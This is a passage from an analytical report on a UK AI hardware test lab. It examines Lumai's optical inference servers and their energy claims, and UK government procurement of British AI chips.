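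That would still be worth knowing, because nobody has published a test of nanosecond switching on a working AI cluster. The fibres in one rack are too short to drift much, so CommonAI could make the test harder at little cost by adding long coils of fibre and warming them. It could also unplug a module while users are running a model. PRISM should keep timing errors small and the remaining GPUs running. If it does, a buyer planning a cluster of thousands of GPUs would have a reason to pay for a larger trial.

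## Computing with light, the fourth cluster

The servers in Cluster 4, called Iris, use beams of light for multiplications that a GPU does with transistors. Lumai, a company that grew out of optics research at the University of Oxford, makes them. On 3 November 2026, Lumai announced that the lab would install several as its first optical inference platform.

David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's technology "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated" in the announcement, carried by Photonics Online. He also thought it could save energy and make AI less dependent on scarce hardware from global suppliers. ARIA did not name the other platforms or publish its evaluation.

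ARIA had turned down proposals for optical computing in 2024. The most likely reason it changed its position is Iris Nova, the first server in Lumai's Iris range, which launched in April (Lumai, 2026). Lumai reported that the server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time, and Bramhavar welcomed a partnership with the company in the same release. Choosing mature hardware makes sense for a lab that wants racks quickly. The supply argument is weaker, because Iris also contains a digital processor and memory, and Lumai expects customers to use ordinary silicon for decode.

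### Multiplying with brightness

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying a matrix (a grid of weights) by a vector (a list of numbers, here the data for one token). *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes how light can do this in three steps. Suppose the vector is (10, 5) and the matrix has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8).

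1. Two light sources shine with brightness 10 and 5. Lenses copy the pair once for each row of the matrix, which makes four beams: 10, 5, 10 and 5.
2. Each beam passes through one pixel of a modulator, a screen whose pixels let through a chosen fraction of the light. The four pixels let through 50%, 20%, 10% and 80%, so the beams come out at 5, 1, 1 and 4.
3. Another lens gathers the first two beams onto one detector, which reads 6, and the last two onto a second detector, which reads 5.

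Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answers: 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 6, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. The light does all the multiplications and additions in one pass, even for a bigger matrix, which needs more pixels. According to Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era*, Iris handles matrices of up to 2,048 by 2,048, or about 4.2 million multiplications per pass.

### Where the energy goes

Lenses need no electricity, and a pixel needs very little to hold its setting. Most of the energy goes into converting numbers to light and back. One converter turns each digital input into a voltage that sets a brightness, and a second measures the current from each detector and turns it into a digital number.

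A matrix with N rows and N columns needs N conversions on the way in and N on the way out, but it performs N × N multiplications. A bigger matrix therefore spreads the cost of conversion over more work. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) assumes 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each number that goes in or comes out, including the laser light. On that assumption, each multiplication costs 200 ÷ N picojoules:

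| Matrix | Conversions | Multiplications | Energy per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1 pJ |
| 256 × 256 | 512 | 65,536 | 0.78 pJ |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,096 | 4.2 million | 0.10 pJ |

For comparison, *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) estimates 0.89 picojoules per multiplication for Nvidia's B200 GPU. The optical method would use more energy than the GPU for matrices smaller than about 225 by 225, and about a ninth as much for matrices of Iris's size. This comparison favours optics because the B200 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the chip works about twice as fast for the same power, which would halve the optical advantage. The comparison also leaves out the energy used by Iris's memory and digital processor.

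Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) describes a photonic design that does most of its arithmetic with light, but the converters that produce its digital output use more energy than any other part. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found an energy benefit mainly with large models and large batches.

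### Noise and negative numbers

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches a detector varies at random. As a fraction of the total, this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of photons, so halving the error takes four times as much light. Wang and colleagues measured an error of 6%, or about 4 bits of precision, with a thousandth of a photon per multiplication. With two photons per multiplication, the error fell to 0.2%, or about 9 bits. More light did not reduce the error further, probably because the pixels were imperfectly aligned and leaked into one another.

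A digital chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers keeps the running total to more bits than that. The exact sum of 2,048 such products can need 27 bits, so an optical detector that reads the total to 8 or 9 bits loses the fine detail. Lumai describes Iris's precision as "INT4/INT8-equivalent", meaning comparable to 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers, but does not define "equivalent". Language models tolerate a lot of rounding, so this precision may be enough, but errors can build up over 80 layers.

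Negative weights need a workaround because brightness can't fall below zero. One method uses two modulators, one for positive weights and one for negative, and subtracts the results. If the 0.2 in the example became −0.2, the first detector would read 5 through one modulator and 1 through the other, giving 4. Wang and colleagues instead add an offset that makes every number positive, then correct for it. Subtraction can magnify the noise. If the positive beams add up to 100 and the negative ones to 98, a 1% error in either total is about half the size of the answer.

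Lumai's founders once avoided the problem differently. In *Fully reconfigurable coherent optical vector-matrix multiplication*, Spall, Guo and colleagues (2020) used laser light, whose waves can cancel as well as add, and criticised brightness-based designs for needing several optical setups. Lumai now says Iris encodes numbers in brightness, so it has apparently accepted that drawback, perhaps because brightness is easier to measure.

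### From 56 rows to 70 billion weights

Spall, now Lumai's chief technology officer, and Guo, now its chief executive, published that work in *Optics Letters*. Their apparatus multiplied vectors of up to 56 numbers. At that size, the typical error was 2.4% of the maximum output. They calculated that such a system could perform 100 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 1 billion for digital devices.

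That estimate counted only the light. It assumed a billion operations a second, so if the modulators, camera and computer together drew just 1 watt, the result would drop to 1 billion operations per joule. An H100 performs about 2.8 trillion per joule, according to its specifications.

The other main experiments are no closer to a product:

| Work | Largest matrix on hardware | Precision | Energy |
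|---|---|---|---|
| Spall and colleagues, 2020 | 56 × 56 | Typical error of 2.4% | Calculated, light only |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 711 × 711 pixels | About 4 to 9 bits | Measured for the light, estimated for a full system |
| Kalinin and colleagues, 2025 | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | Projected, 500 trillion operations a second per watt |
| Na and colleagues, 2025 | None, design study | Not tested | Projected, 74 trillion operations a second per watt |

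Wang and colleagues used the screen of a 2016 Google phone as their light source. Their system recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy on 130 test images. Each image required 89,400 multiplications, for which the detectors received about 1 picojoule of light in total. An electronic chip uses about that much energy for a single multiplication. But the sensitive detector could read only one total at a time, so the system was too slow for a product.

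*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that avoids most conversions between analogue and digital signals. The signal circulates between optics and analogue electronics, taking about 20 nanoseconds per loop, and the machine converts it to digital form only once it settles. This suits a special kind of model that repeats one calculation until the answer stops changing, but not Llama. In *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025), Na, Cheng and colleagues propose a chip for GPT-3, an older language model with 175 billion weights, but they did not build it.

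Berloff, Koptev and Malkov wrote in *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data* (April 2026) that no demonstration of an analogue optical computer had gone beyond small image tests. They simulated Microsoft's machine on mortgage decisions, where it scored 94.6%, against 97.9% for a standard digital method. The model's design and the way it encoded the data limited the score, while imperfections in the hardware made no measurable difference, which is mildly encouraging for optical hardware.

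Lumai launched Iris Nova the same month. A 70-billion-weight model is vastly larger than Microsoft's 256 weights, though Iris can load the model in blocks and leave some of the work to its digital processor. The launch release gave no speed in tokens per second, power reading or accuracy score. Lumai also did not disclose how much of the arithmetic is done optically, and a hybrid server could run Llama while doing most of it digitally.

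Most of Lumai's competitors have turned from computing to communication. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presented a working photonic processor, but the company judged connecting chips to be the better business and wrote in the foreword that it was "fully committed" to it. The 2026 survey found that communication was also the nearest market for optical computing companies generally. Lumai may have a better design, since lenses allow much larger matrices than flat optical chips do.

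### Lumai's claims

Lumai (2025) first published three of its main figures in April 2025, a year before Iris existed, when it announced raising more than $10 million. The figures were design targets then and have hardly changed since.

| Claim | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% less power | Conventional systems, or a whole data centre | Target since 2025 |
| 50 times the speed | Unnamed silicon accelerators | Target since 2025, on the company's "roadmap" |
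| About a tenth of the cost of ownership | Conventional GPU systems | Target since 2025 |
| At least 16 times the energy efficiency per inference | Silicon-only systems | No test cited |
| About 10 times the computing per watt, in prefill | "GPU-based equivalents" | Lumai's own test of Iris Nova |

In April 2026 Lumai claimed "up to" 90% lower energy use than conventional architectures. By November this had become a much bigger claim, a potential 90% cut in a data centre's power consumption. Lumai sells Iris mainly for prefill, so decode, networking and cooling would still need electricity. If prefill accounted for 40% of the total and Iris did it with a tenth of the power, the total would fall by 36%.

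Lumai's home page describes "a roadmap to deliver 50x the performance", but Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* describes the processor as already "at least 50x faster". To be 50 times faster than an H100's rated speed, a single 2,048-wide optical engine would have to make about 12 billion passes a second. Wang and colleagues thought more than 10 billion passes a second were possible in principle, but demonstrated only about 10 million. Iris could use several engines at once, but Lumai's product page doesn't give their number or speed.

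**Cost.** The illustrative commercial rack described earlier costs £25.12 an hour, so a tenth of that would be about £2.51. With 90% less power, electricity would take 80p, and the rest would cover a £60,000 machine instead of a £600,000 one. Lumai would therefore need to cut the hardware cost tenfold too. Its lenses may be cheap, but it isn't clear that the converters, memory and digital processor are. A buyer would still have to pay for the decode chips.

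**Energy per inference.** The 16-fold claim covers Iris working with silicon decode chips, so it should include both phases. Even if prefill used no energy, the whole job could become 16 times more efficient only if prefill had originally used 94% of the energy. The tenfold gain Lumai reports from its test can't make the whole job more than ten times more efficient unless the decode chips improve too. Lumai may have had better decode chips or a later server than Nova in mind, but then it should not credit Nova's optics with the whole gain.

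The tenfold figure, from Lumai's *The Next AI Infrastructure Challenge Is Before the First Token* (2026), is the most believable and is close to the rough ninefold advantage calculated above. Lumai did not identify the GPU, the prompt length or where it measured the power. Its staff have also described the result inconsistently. In July, Spall (2026) wrote in *Why Disaggregated Inference Needs Two Different Solutions* that Iris "will deliver" about ten times less energy per inference. In August, Lumai's head of product, Burr (2026), presented the same saving as already achieved in *Prefill Is the Bottleneck Nobody's Solving*. Energy per inference normally includes decode, which the prefill test did not cover.

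These claims don't agree. A machine that was 50 times faster and drew a tenth of the power would be 500 times more efficient, far more than 10 or 16. If the 90% saving is for the same amount of work, it means a tenfold gain, which matches the test. Lumai also advertises its next servers, Aura and Tetra, at 100 trillion operations a second per watt, about 35 times an H100's rated figure. Burr wrote that Nova would be "deployed as a cluster", so the lab will probably receive Nova, and results from cluster 4 may show little about Aura and Tetra's efficiency.

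ARIA repeats the 90% and 50-times claims without qualification on its web page for the lab, which is a poor start for an independent test of them.

### Why decode stays on silicon

The optical method saves energy only while the weights stay fixed. An engine can hold 4.2 million weights at once, so it has to load a 70-billion-weight model in about 16,700 blocks. It must set 4.2 million pixels for each new block, and if it uses the block for only one vector, it has set one pixel for every multiplication.

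In prefill, the engine can load a block and send the data for every token in the prompt through it. In decode, it gets only one vector per user before it needs the next block. Spall and colleagues noted in 2020 that commercial mirror arrays could change pattern 20,000 times a second, or once every 50 microseconds. If an engine used such an array for its weights and processed a billion vectors a second, its time would divide like this:

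| Work | Vectors per block | Calculating | Changing weights | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode for 32 users | 32 | 0.03 µs | 50 µs | 0.06% |
| Prefill, two-page letter | 1,000 | 1 µs | 50 µs | 2% |
| Prefill, 140,000-token prompt | 140,000 | 140 µs | 50 µs | 74% |

One such engine would need 0.83 seconds for each decode step, about 20 times as long as the GPU in the earlier example. It would also be slower than an H100 at reading the letter. Iris must therefore change its weights much faster than this or split them among many engines. A buyer would want to know which, because the choice determines how long a prompt must be before optics is worth using.

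In a modern mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, a 1,000-token prompt gives each expert only about 62 tokens, so the engine gets much less use out of each block. Spall argues that this is manageable if the operator processes many requests together. Iris Nova's published demonstrations, however, used Llama models, which apply all their weights to every token.

The second is attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. Burr (2026) explains in *What Happens in Prefill?* that attention uses no stored weights and that its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. Both sets of numbers it multiplies come from the user's text, so nothing stays fixed on the modulator for long. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 70B, attention accounts for about 1% of the arithmetic in a 1,000-token prompt but 57% at 140,000 tokens. The longest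 prompts make the best use of Iris's fixed weights, but they also contain the most attention work, which suits Iris least. Lumai has not said whether its optical engine handles attention.

### Which work has enough prefill

Even if the 50-times claim is true for prefill, the rest of the job limits the benefit. If prefill takes 40% of the time and becomes 50 times faster, the whole job runs

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/50) = 1.64 times faster

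Infinitely fast prefill would raise this only to 1.67. Prefill's share depends on how long the input is compared with the output. The table uses the earlier 70-billion-weight model and assumes an H100's rated speed for prefill, memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second, 32 users sharing each decode step and enough memory for their caches. It ignores the arithmetic of attention.

| Job | Prompt | Answer | Prefill's share of machine time | Gain if prefill is 50 times faster |
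|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a letter | 1,000 tokens | 300 tokens | 16% | 1.2 times |
| Summarise a long report | 20,000 tokens | 300 tokens | 54% | 2.1 times |
| Sort a long report into a category | 20,000 tokens | 1 token | Nearly all | Nearly 50 times |

Real GPUs run prefill below their rated speed, so prefill's true share would be somewhat higher. The first token of an answer comes from prefill, so a one-word answer needs almost no decode. The best customers for Iris would therefore be those who need short answers about long texts, such as an insurer sorting claims or a law firm checking thousands of contracts for one clause.

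Lumai also lists coding agents, but the case for them is weaker than it looks because of the cache reuse described earlier. When 99% of a 140,000-token history is already cached, only 1,400 tokens need prefill. An agent that keeps opening new files would benefit more.

### What the rack has to measure

To show how much the light contributes, CommonAI should run the same model on Iris twice, first with the optical engine doing the multiplications and then with a good GPU doing them. Burr, in *Photonics*, describes a compiler that moves matrix-heavy steps to the optical engine automatically. CommonAI could use it to record what share of the arithmetic the engine performs.

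The commercial rival should also separate prefill from decode, because beating a single type of GPU that does both jobs would prove much less. *Disaggregated inferencing* describes how Microsoft's SplitWise project raised throughput and lowered costs without optics, by using newer GPUs for prefill and older ones for decode. NVIDIA now sells Vera Rubin and Groq 3 LPX racks for different kinds of inference work.

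Both systems need power meters at the wall that also cover the decode chips. CommonAI should test short, medium and very long prompts, with and without a reusable history, and include a mixture-of-experts model. It should report the time to first token and the energy used for each complete answer. It should also check the answers against those from an ordinary digital copy of the model.

The lab should then repeat the accuracy checks for weeks. Wang and colleagues focused each beam to a spot 6.5 thousandths of a millimetre wide on a pixel 9.2 thousandths wide, so a tiny shift would spill light onto the neighbouring pixel. Lumai's product may be sturdier than a laboratory setup, but data centres are warm and their fans vibrate. If Iris needs frequent recalibration, the lab should include the lost time in its cost per token. The results would be useful well beyond the lab, because the government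 has already chosen Lumai as a supplier for its AI Research Resource.

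## From a successful test to a paying customer

A startup's hardware can do well in the lab and still have no buyers. Operators of large data centres want to see new hardware run reliably at scale before ordering it, because a faulty rack costs money every hour it is down, but the startup can't build at that scale until somebody pays for it. ARIA says makers of single components face a further obstacle because large, closed systems dominate the market, leaving no open platform on which to show a component working.

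DSIT says hardware companies tend to run out of money at two points: between a proof of concept and a validated product, and between an early deployment and commercial scale. The lab can help with the first by testing a rack or two, but companies need a large order to get past the second.

Some companies manage without public customers. Etched had more than $1 billion in contracts before it shipped its first racks, and Fractile, the British chip startup that ARIA funded in 2024, announced a £165 million funding round in May 2026. The gap is widest for companies whose technology is too unusual or too early to attract that kind of money.

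### A shop window for chips

On the day CommonAI announced the lab, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published an article by Bramhavar, "AI hardware startups need a shop window. Britain can provide it." It appeared in *Post Haste*, the Centre's series of quick opinion pieces, where the listing also credits ARIA. A notice about the series, printed above Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, states that the Centre does not necessarily endorse its contributors' views. The shop-window argument is therefore the lab's own case, published by the think tank.

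The argument is still reasonable, because a buyer who can run their own model on a startup's chip, in a working rack, doesn't have to rely on the startup's marketing. DSIT hopes the lab will show new hardware to leading AI developers and to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. BusinessCloud, a business news site, makes a similar case for data centres that buy British, and imagines a hyperscaler's reaction: "I've seen this technology work; I want it in my data centres."

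A good result on one rack at the lab is more likely to get a startup into a customer's trial than to win an order. Hyperscalers have their own test engineers, and some design their own chips, so they would repeat any test that mattered to them.

The metaphor also fits poorly with the lab's job as a tester, because shopkeepers put their best goods in the window. A buyer has reason to trust a good result from the lab only if CommonAI would also have published a bad one, and ARIA hasn't promised that it will.

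The AIRR Foundry at Durham University will soon offer a similar service to the lab's. On 8 December the government announced £9.8 million for the Foundry, a specialist supercomputer on which British companies can demonstrate hardware to customers and investors. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) describes the Foundry and raises the government's contribution to the lab from £20 million to £25 million. It is unclear how the lab and the Foundry will divide the work.

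### The rest of the public money

The lab is a small part of the UK AI Hardware Plan, which DSIT published in June 2026. The plan's main sums are £750 million for a new supercomputer, up to £150 million for a venture fund, £120 million for innovation, £80 million for skills and £18 million for hardware security. They add up to £1.118 billion, which matches the advertised "over £1.1 billion". The supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of the total, and the lab's original £20 million for less than 2%.

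These are the parts most likely to matter to a chip startup, with two schemes from outside the plan at the end:

| Scheme | Money | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation spending, including the lab | £120 million | UK-based companies; grants, shared research and help with prototypes |
| Advance market commitment | £150 million | New inference hardware that beats the best available |
| Second purchase of specialised chips | £250 million | For the supercomputer's second phase, in 2029–30 |
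| Playground Global fund | Up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank | UK-based hardware companies |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | The state invests in British AI companies, with priority for computing |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | Up to £100 million | UK-registered startups and small or medium-sized companies |

The advance market commitment and the second purchase come out of the supercomputer's £750 million. The remaining £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related costs.

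Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm whose partners include former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, is to open its first office outside the US in Britain. Its fund was to receive the British Business Bank's largest investment in a single fund. In June the fund still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

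The procurement scheme has the most direct link to the lab. Sovereign AI, the government body that invests in AI companies, opened it with four challenges, on the health service, defence, AI agents and efficient computing. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* says the business department and the lab lead the computing challenge. Applicants propose hardware or software that would make the country's public AI computers more efficient. They keep their intellectual property and may sell the result elsewhere, according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. Sovereign AI has not divided the £100 million between the challenges, but an equal split would give computing £25 million.

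This could suit a company like Oriole or Callosum well, because the company could try one component in a public supercomputer without having to supply a whole hall of racks. But if the lab helps choose the winners, its partners would be applying to people who have spent months working with them, so the lab would need a recusal rule here too.

### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy something that isn't yet on sale, provided it meets a specification agreed beforehand. The supplier can use the promise to raise money from investors and finish the product. The British government modelled its scheme on its purchases of Covid vaccines, according to a news story from November 2025, *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The government first promised £100 million and raised this to £150 million in June.

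The promise removes the risk that nobody will want a working product, but the supplier may still fail to make one. A lab test addresses that second risk by revealing early whether the technology is any good. An invented example shows how the promise and the test work together.

Suppose investors must spend £20 million to turn a prototype into a product, with a 50% chance that the product works. If it works, there is a 25% chance of finding customers worth £100 million in profit. The expected return is 0.5 × 0.25 × £100 million, or £12.5 million, so a sensible investor declines. Now suppose the government promises an order worth £20 million in profit if the product works, and the chance of finding the other customers rises to 50% because they can see it installed. The expected return becomes 0.5 × (£20 million + £50 million), or £35 million.

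A free lab test that reliably showed whether the product would work would let investors avoid spending the £20 million on a failure:

| Public help | Expected gain or loss after the £20 million |
|---|---|
| None | −£7.5 million |
| Lab test only | +£2.5 million |
| Purchase promise only | +£15 million |
| Both | +£25 million |

No real test is that reliable. But the lab test keeps its value even if it comes after the government signs the contract, as long as it comes before the £20 million is spent.

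The government wants hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware", and will install successful products in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that British researchers, small companies and public bodies use for free. If commercial chips keep improving at Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, the best ones will offer about 1.6 times as much computing per pound in early 2028 as in December 2026. A new chip 1.5 times as good as today's best would therefore pass the test if "current" means at signing, but fail if it means at delivery.

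Medicines regulators decided whether the vaccines worked, but the government named nobody to do the same for chips in its June description of the scheme. The lab would be an obvious candidate if outsiders could check its measurements.

### The first three contracts

On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies: Fractile, Lumai and OLIX, another chip startup. The contracts use nearly all of the £150 million. In June, RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) had said it was unclear whether the government would reserve the money for British firms, but all the contracts went to them.

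The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's announcement, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026), leads with the 450 jobs that ministers expect the deal to create. Its main text gives no individual contract prices, delivery dates or performance targets. Lumai's chief executive says the company will supply its Iris servers, and Fractile's chief executive expects researchers and the government's AI Security Institute to use his company's hardware.

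DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice seeking a host for the new supercomputer, is the best guide to timing. DSIT planned to bring hardware from the advance market commitment into service in early 2028, in a first phase drawing up to 10 megawatts. It also planned to award the contracts in the summer, so they were at least two months late.

The illustrative rack used earlier costs £600,000 and draws 40 kilowatts. At that price, £146.8 million would buy about 245 racks, drawing 9.8 megawatts in total, or about 80 racks from each company if they shared the money equally. The real number may be much lower, because early versions of new hardware will probably cost more and the first phase must also include some conventional equipment. It would still be a big step up for Lumai, which is sending the lab only "several" servers.

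In July DSIT had no site for the machine. It asked interested organisations to reply by 10 August with evidence that they could supply the power and cooling on time, and to explain how they would install and test the new hardware. CommonAI is supposed to be learning to do this work, but DSIT didn't mention the lab in its notice. If the chips are ready before the building, somebody will have to pay for the delay, and a startup could least afford it.

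The state also part-owns two of its new suppliers. Sovereign AI invested in OLIX in a funding round announced in August. On 11 November, less than four weeks before the contracts, the government announced that Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank were investing in Fractile (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). A large order makes those stakes more valuable. Sovereign AI is open about combining investment with procurement, and a company that has both is more likely to survive. But ministers now have a financial reason, as well as a political one, to want these chips to pass. Callosum, the lab's partner for cluster 2, was the first company to receive money from Sovereign AI.

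### Did the lab's results count?

The lab's tests almost certainly didn't influence the government's procurement. Neither Fractile nor OLIX is a partner in any of the lab's four clusters. Lumai is, but it announced on 3 November that it would deploy servers there, and Reynolds announced Lumai's government contract 33 days later. The lab could hardly have installed the servers, tested them and reported to the government in time to affect a procurement that was already late. The main text of the December announcement doesn't mention the lab.

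Officials may have seen ARIA's unpublished evaluation of Lumai's technology, but it would count as expert advice, and outsiders can't learn from it how a rack performs.

The government has tended to describe the lab's progress generously. In June it wrote that the lab was "already delivering results", citing as its example a system that Oriole had not yet deployed. On 8 December it described the lab as "already running real workloads on British hardware", without identifying the hardware or giving a measurement.

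Under DSIT's plan, companies would develop a technology, demonstrate it, deploy it and then scale up. DSIT expected Sovereign AI to work with the lab to validate hardware before it went into the AIRR. Lumai instead won the deployment contract before the demonstration. As the invented example shows, this needn't waste public money if the lab tests Iris before Lumai builds most of the servers. With around a year to go, there is time to run those tests.

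However, a bad result would now embarrass the customer as well as the supplier, and that customer helps pay for the lab. The £250 million purchase is a better opportunity to use the lab's evidence. The government plans to spend that money on specialised chips "as the most promising technologies mature", and it could require every bidder to submit results from the lab or a published benchmark.

### Small sums and large rivals

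When Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, announced the original £100 million promise, she conceded that it "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the US and China. The final contracts, at roughly $200 million, equal less than two days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that British technology executives asked the government in September for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure. That is about 18 times the whole hardware plan.

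Kendall replied that the money was about "showing leadership" in fields where Britain could be among the best in the world. A stronger reply is that the sums are large for the companies receiving them. An equal share of £146.8 million would be about £49 million, which is 30% of Fractile's funding round in May and several times the "more than $10 million" that Lumai announced raising in 2025. Unlike investment, income from sales doesn't require the founders to give up shares.

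The government's ambitions for the industry are harder to defend at this level of spending. The government calculated that 5% of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion a year in the early 2030s, a target that *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) gives as £37 billion. A government study published on the same day as the plan put the entire British semiconductor sector's revenue at £10.6 billion and forecast about £14 billion for 2030, or £17 billion with high growth. A few hundred million pounds of orders could establish two or three companies, but can't plausibly close the £20 billion gap between the high-growth forecast and the target.

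### Foreign factories and foreign buyers

Britain designs advanced chips but doesn't make the most advanced ones. DSIT accepts this and notes that small companies struggle to get access to the leading factories abroad. So the new hardware may reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia but leave it just as dependent on foreign manufacturing.

Defenders of the policy think ownership of the designs matters more. BusinessCloud argues that Britain needs to control valuable intellectual property but needn't own every link in the supply chain. Five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing, according to the government's text of *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, in which she also denied that sovereignty meant isolation. *UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article published by the University of Bristol, points to British firms that lost access to a leading AI model overnight because of a decision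 in another country, and warns that renting AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch".

Owning the machines does protect against that. If a foreign factory stopped deliveries, an Iris server already in Britain would keep working, whereas a rented model can be withdrawn in an afternoon. But the country couldn't replace broken chips or add new ones, so the protection would weaken over a few years.

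Optical parts may be a better prospect for British manufacturing, since DSIT counts photonics among the country's specialist strengths. In *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, the Council for Science and Technology expected AI chips to need optical connections soon and recommended more training in the field. That would help Oriole and Lumai more than a company whose whole product is an advanced silicon chip.

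Even the designs may not stay in British ownership. Miles (2026), in *Startup success is rare enough in the UK without any more taxes*, warns that higher taxes on successful startups would lead more university spinouts to sell early to foreign buyers, taking their intellectual property with them. Kendall similarly wrote that in earlier technology waves, British companies "sold early, moved abroad, or were out-muscled" by rivals with more support at home.

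In *24 Months*, Kendall offers Inmos as the model to follow, a Bristol chip company that the Callaghan government invested in during the 1970s. Some of its former staff later helped to build Arm. She calls the investment a "brave procurement decision", although by her own account the state bought into the company rather than buying its chips. The precedent therefore supports the Sovereign AI Fund better than the advance market commitment. It also illustrates the problem she wants to solve. A Franco-Italian company ended up owning Inmos, and Japan's SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and Graphcore, which she also credits to Inmos, in 2024.

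An early government order gives founders a reason to stay, but it also makes their company more attractive to buyers. Ministers can block a takeover under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but only on security grounds. The procurement scheme lets companies keep their intellectual property, which benefits them but also leaves them free to sell it. Even after a sale, Britain would gain if the engineers stayed and started new companies, as Inmos engineers did.

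### Picking the wrong companies

Officials have chosen three young companies with little or no record of supplying hardware on this scale. Kendall responded to the fear of bad choices by acknowledging that some of Sovereign AI's bets will fail and writing that the government should keep backing the team. A public watchdog went further in October, calling the government "far too cautious" about British startups, according to Koopman (2026), in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*.

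Spreading the money over three companies makes it more likely that at least one will deliver hardware that meets its targets. If each had a 40% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 78%. Their chances aren't fully independent, because a delay to the building would hurt all three.

A purchase promise should also protect the taxpayer better than a grant does, because the buyer pays for something that works. In this case, that protection depends on the contracts. If the government pays in stages while the companies develop their products, as hardware startups often need, much of the money could be spent before anyone tests them. The government could settle the question by publishing the payment schedule and performance targets, without revealing any company's design.

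Choosing badly can also mean overlooking someone better. In a comment under Kendall's essay, a founder complained of spending two years trying to show officials a British AI product and receiving a form letter months after writing. One complaint is weak evidence about the system, but a lab that accepted applications from anyone, judged them by published criteria and released the results would give such founders a way to get their product considered.

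The prime minister disbanded DSIT, the department that wrote the plan, and set up an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to Coleman and Lawrence. Binding contracts should survive a reorganisation, but the £250 million purchase is at greater risk because it is so far only a plan.

### Electricity and ordinary computers

*The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Britain needs its own computing capacity, and that partnerships with AI companies are not enough to build competitive firms. On this view, novel chips are a distraction from the shortage of ordinary ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* judged that, at the current pace of construction, the country was unlikely to reach its target of 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. It blamed slow planning, a constrained grid and rapidly rising industrial energy costs.

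The new supercomputer partly addresses Sherman's point, because its £350 million for conventional equipment and buildings is more than twice the value of the three startup contracts. Electricity is harder to deal with. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, running 10 megawatts all year costs about £17.5 million, or £70 million over four years, which is nearly half of what the government has agreed to pay the three companies. DSIT asked potential hosts about their electricity prices, discounts and exposure to future increases.

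Expensive electricity makes Britain a better place to sell efficient chips. In the illustrative rack, cutting power use by 90% would make tokens 1.2 times cheaper with electricity at 10p per kilowatt-hour, 1.4 times cheaper at 20p and 1.6 times cheaper at 30p. A British data centre therefore has more reason to try Iris than one with cheap power. But high electricity prices may also persuade an AI company to build its data centre in another country, where a British startup would have to compete for the order without its home government as a customer.

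Public orders can't make up for that. The government's modelling puts public-sector demand at only 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, about a thirtieth of the 6-gigawatt target, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *3 Big Ideas*. The think tank wants the state to sign early leases for only the capacity it needs. Most customers for any chip that succeeds in the lab will have to be private companies, many of them abroad.
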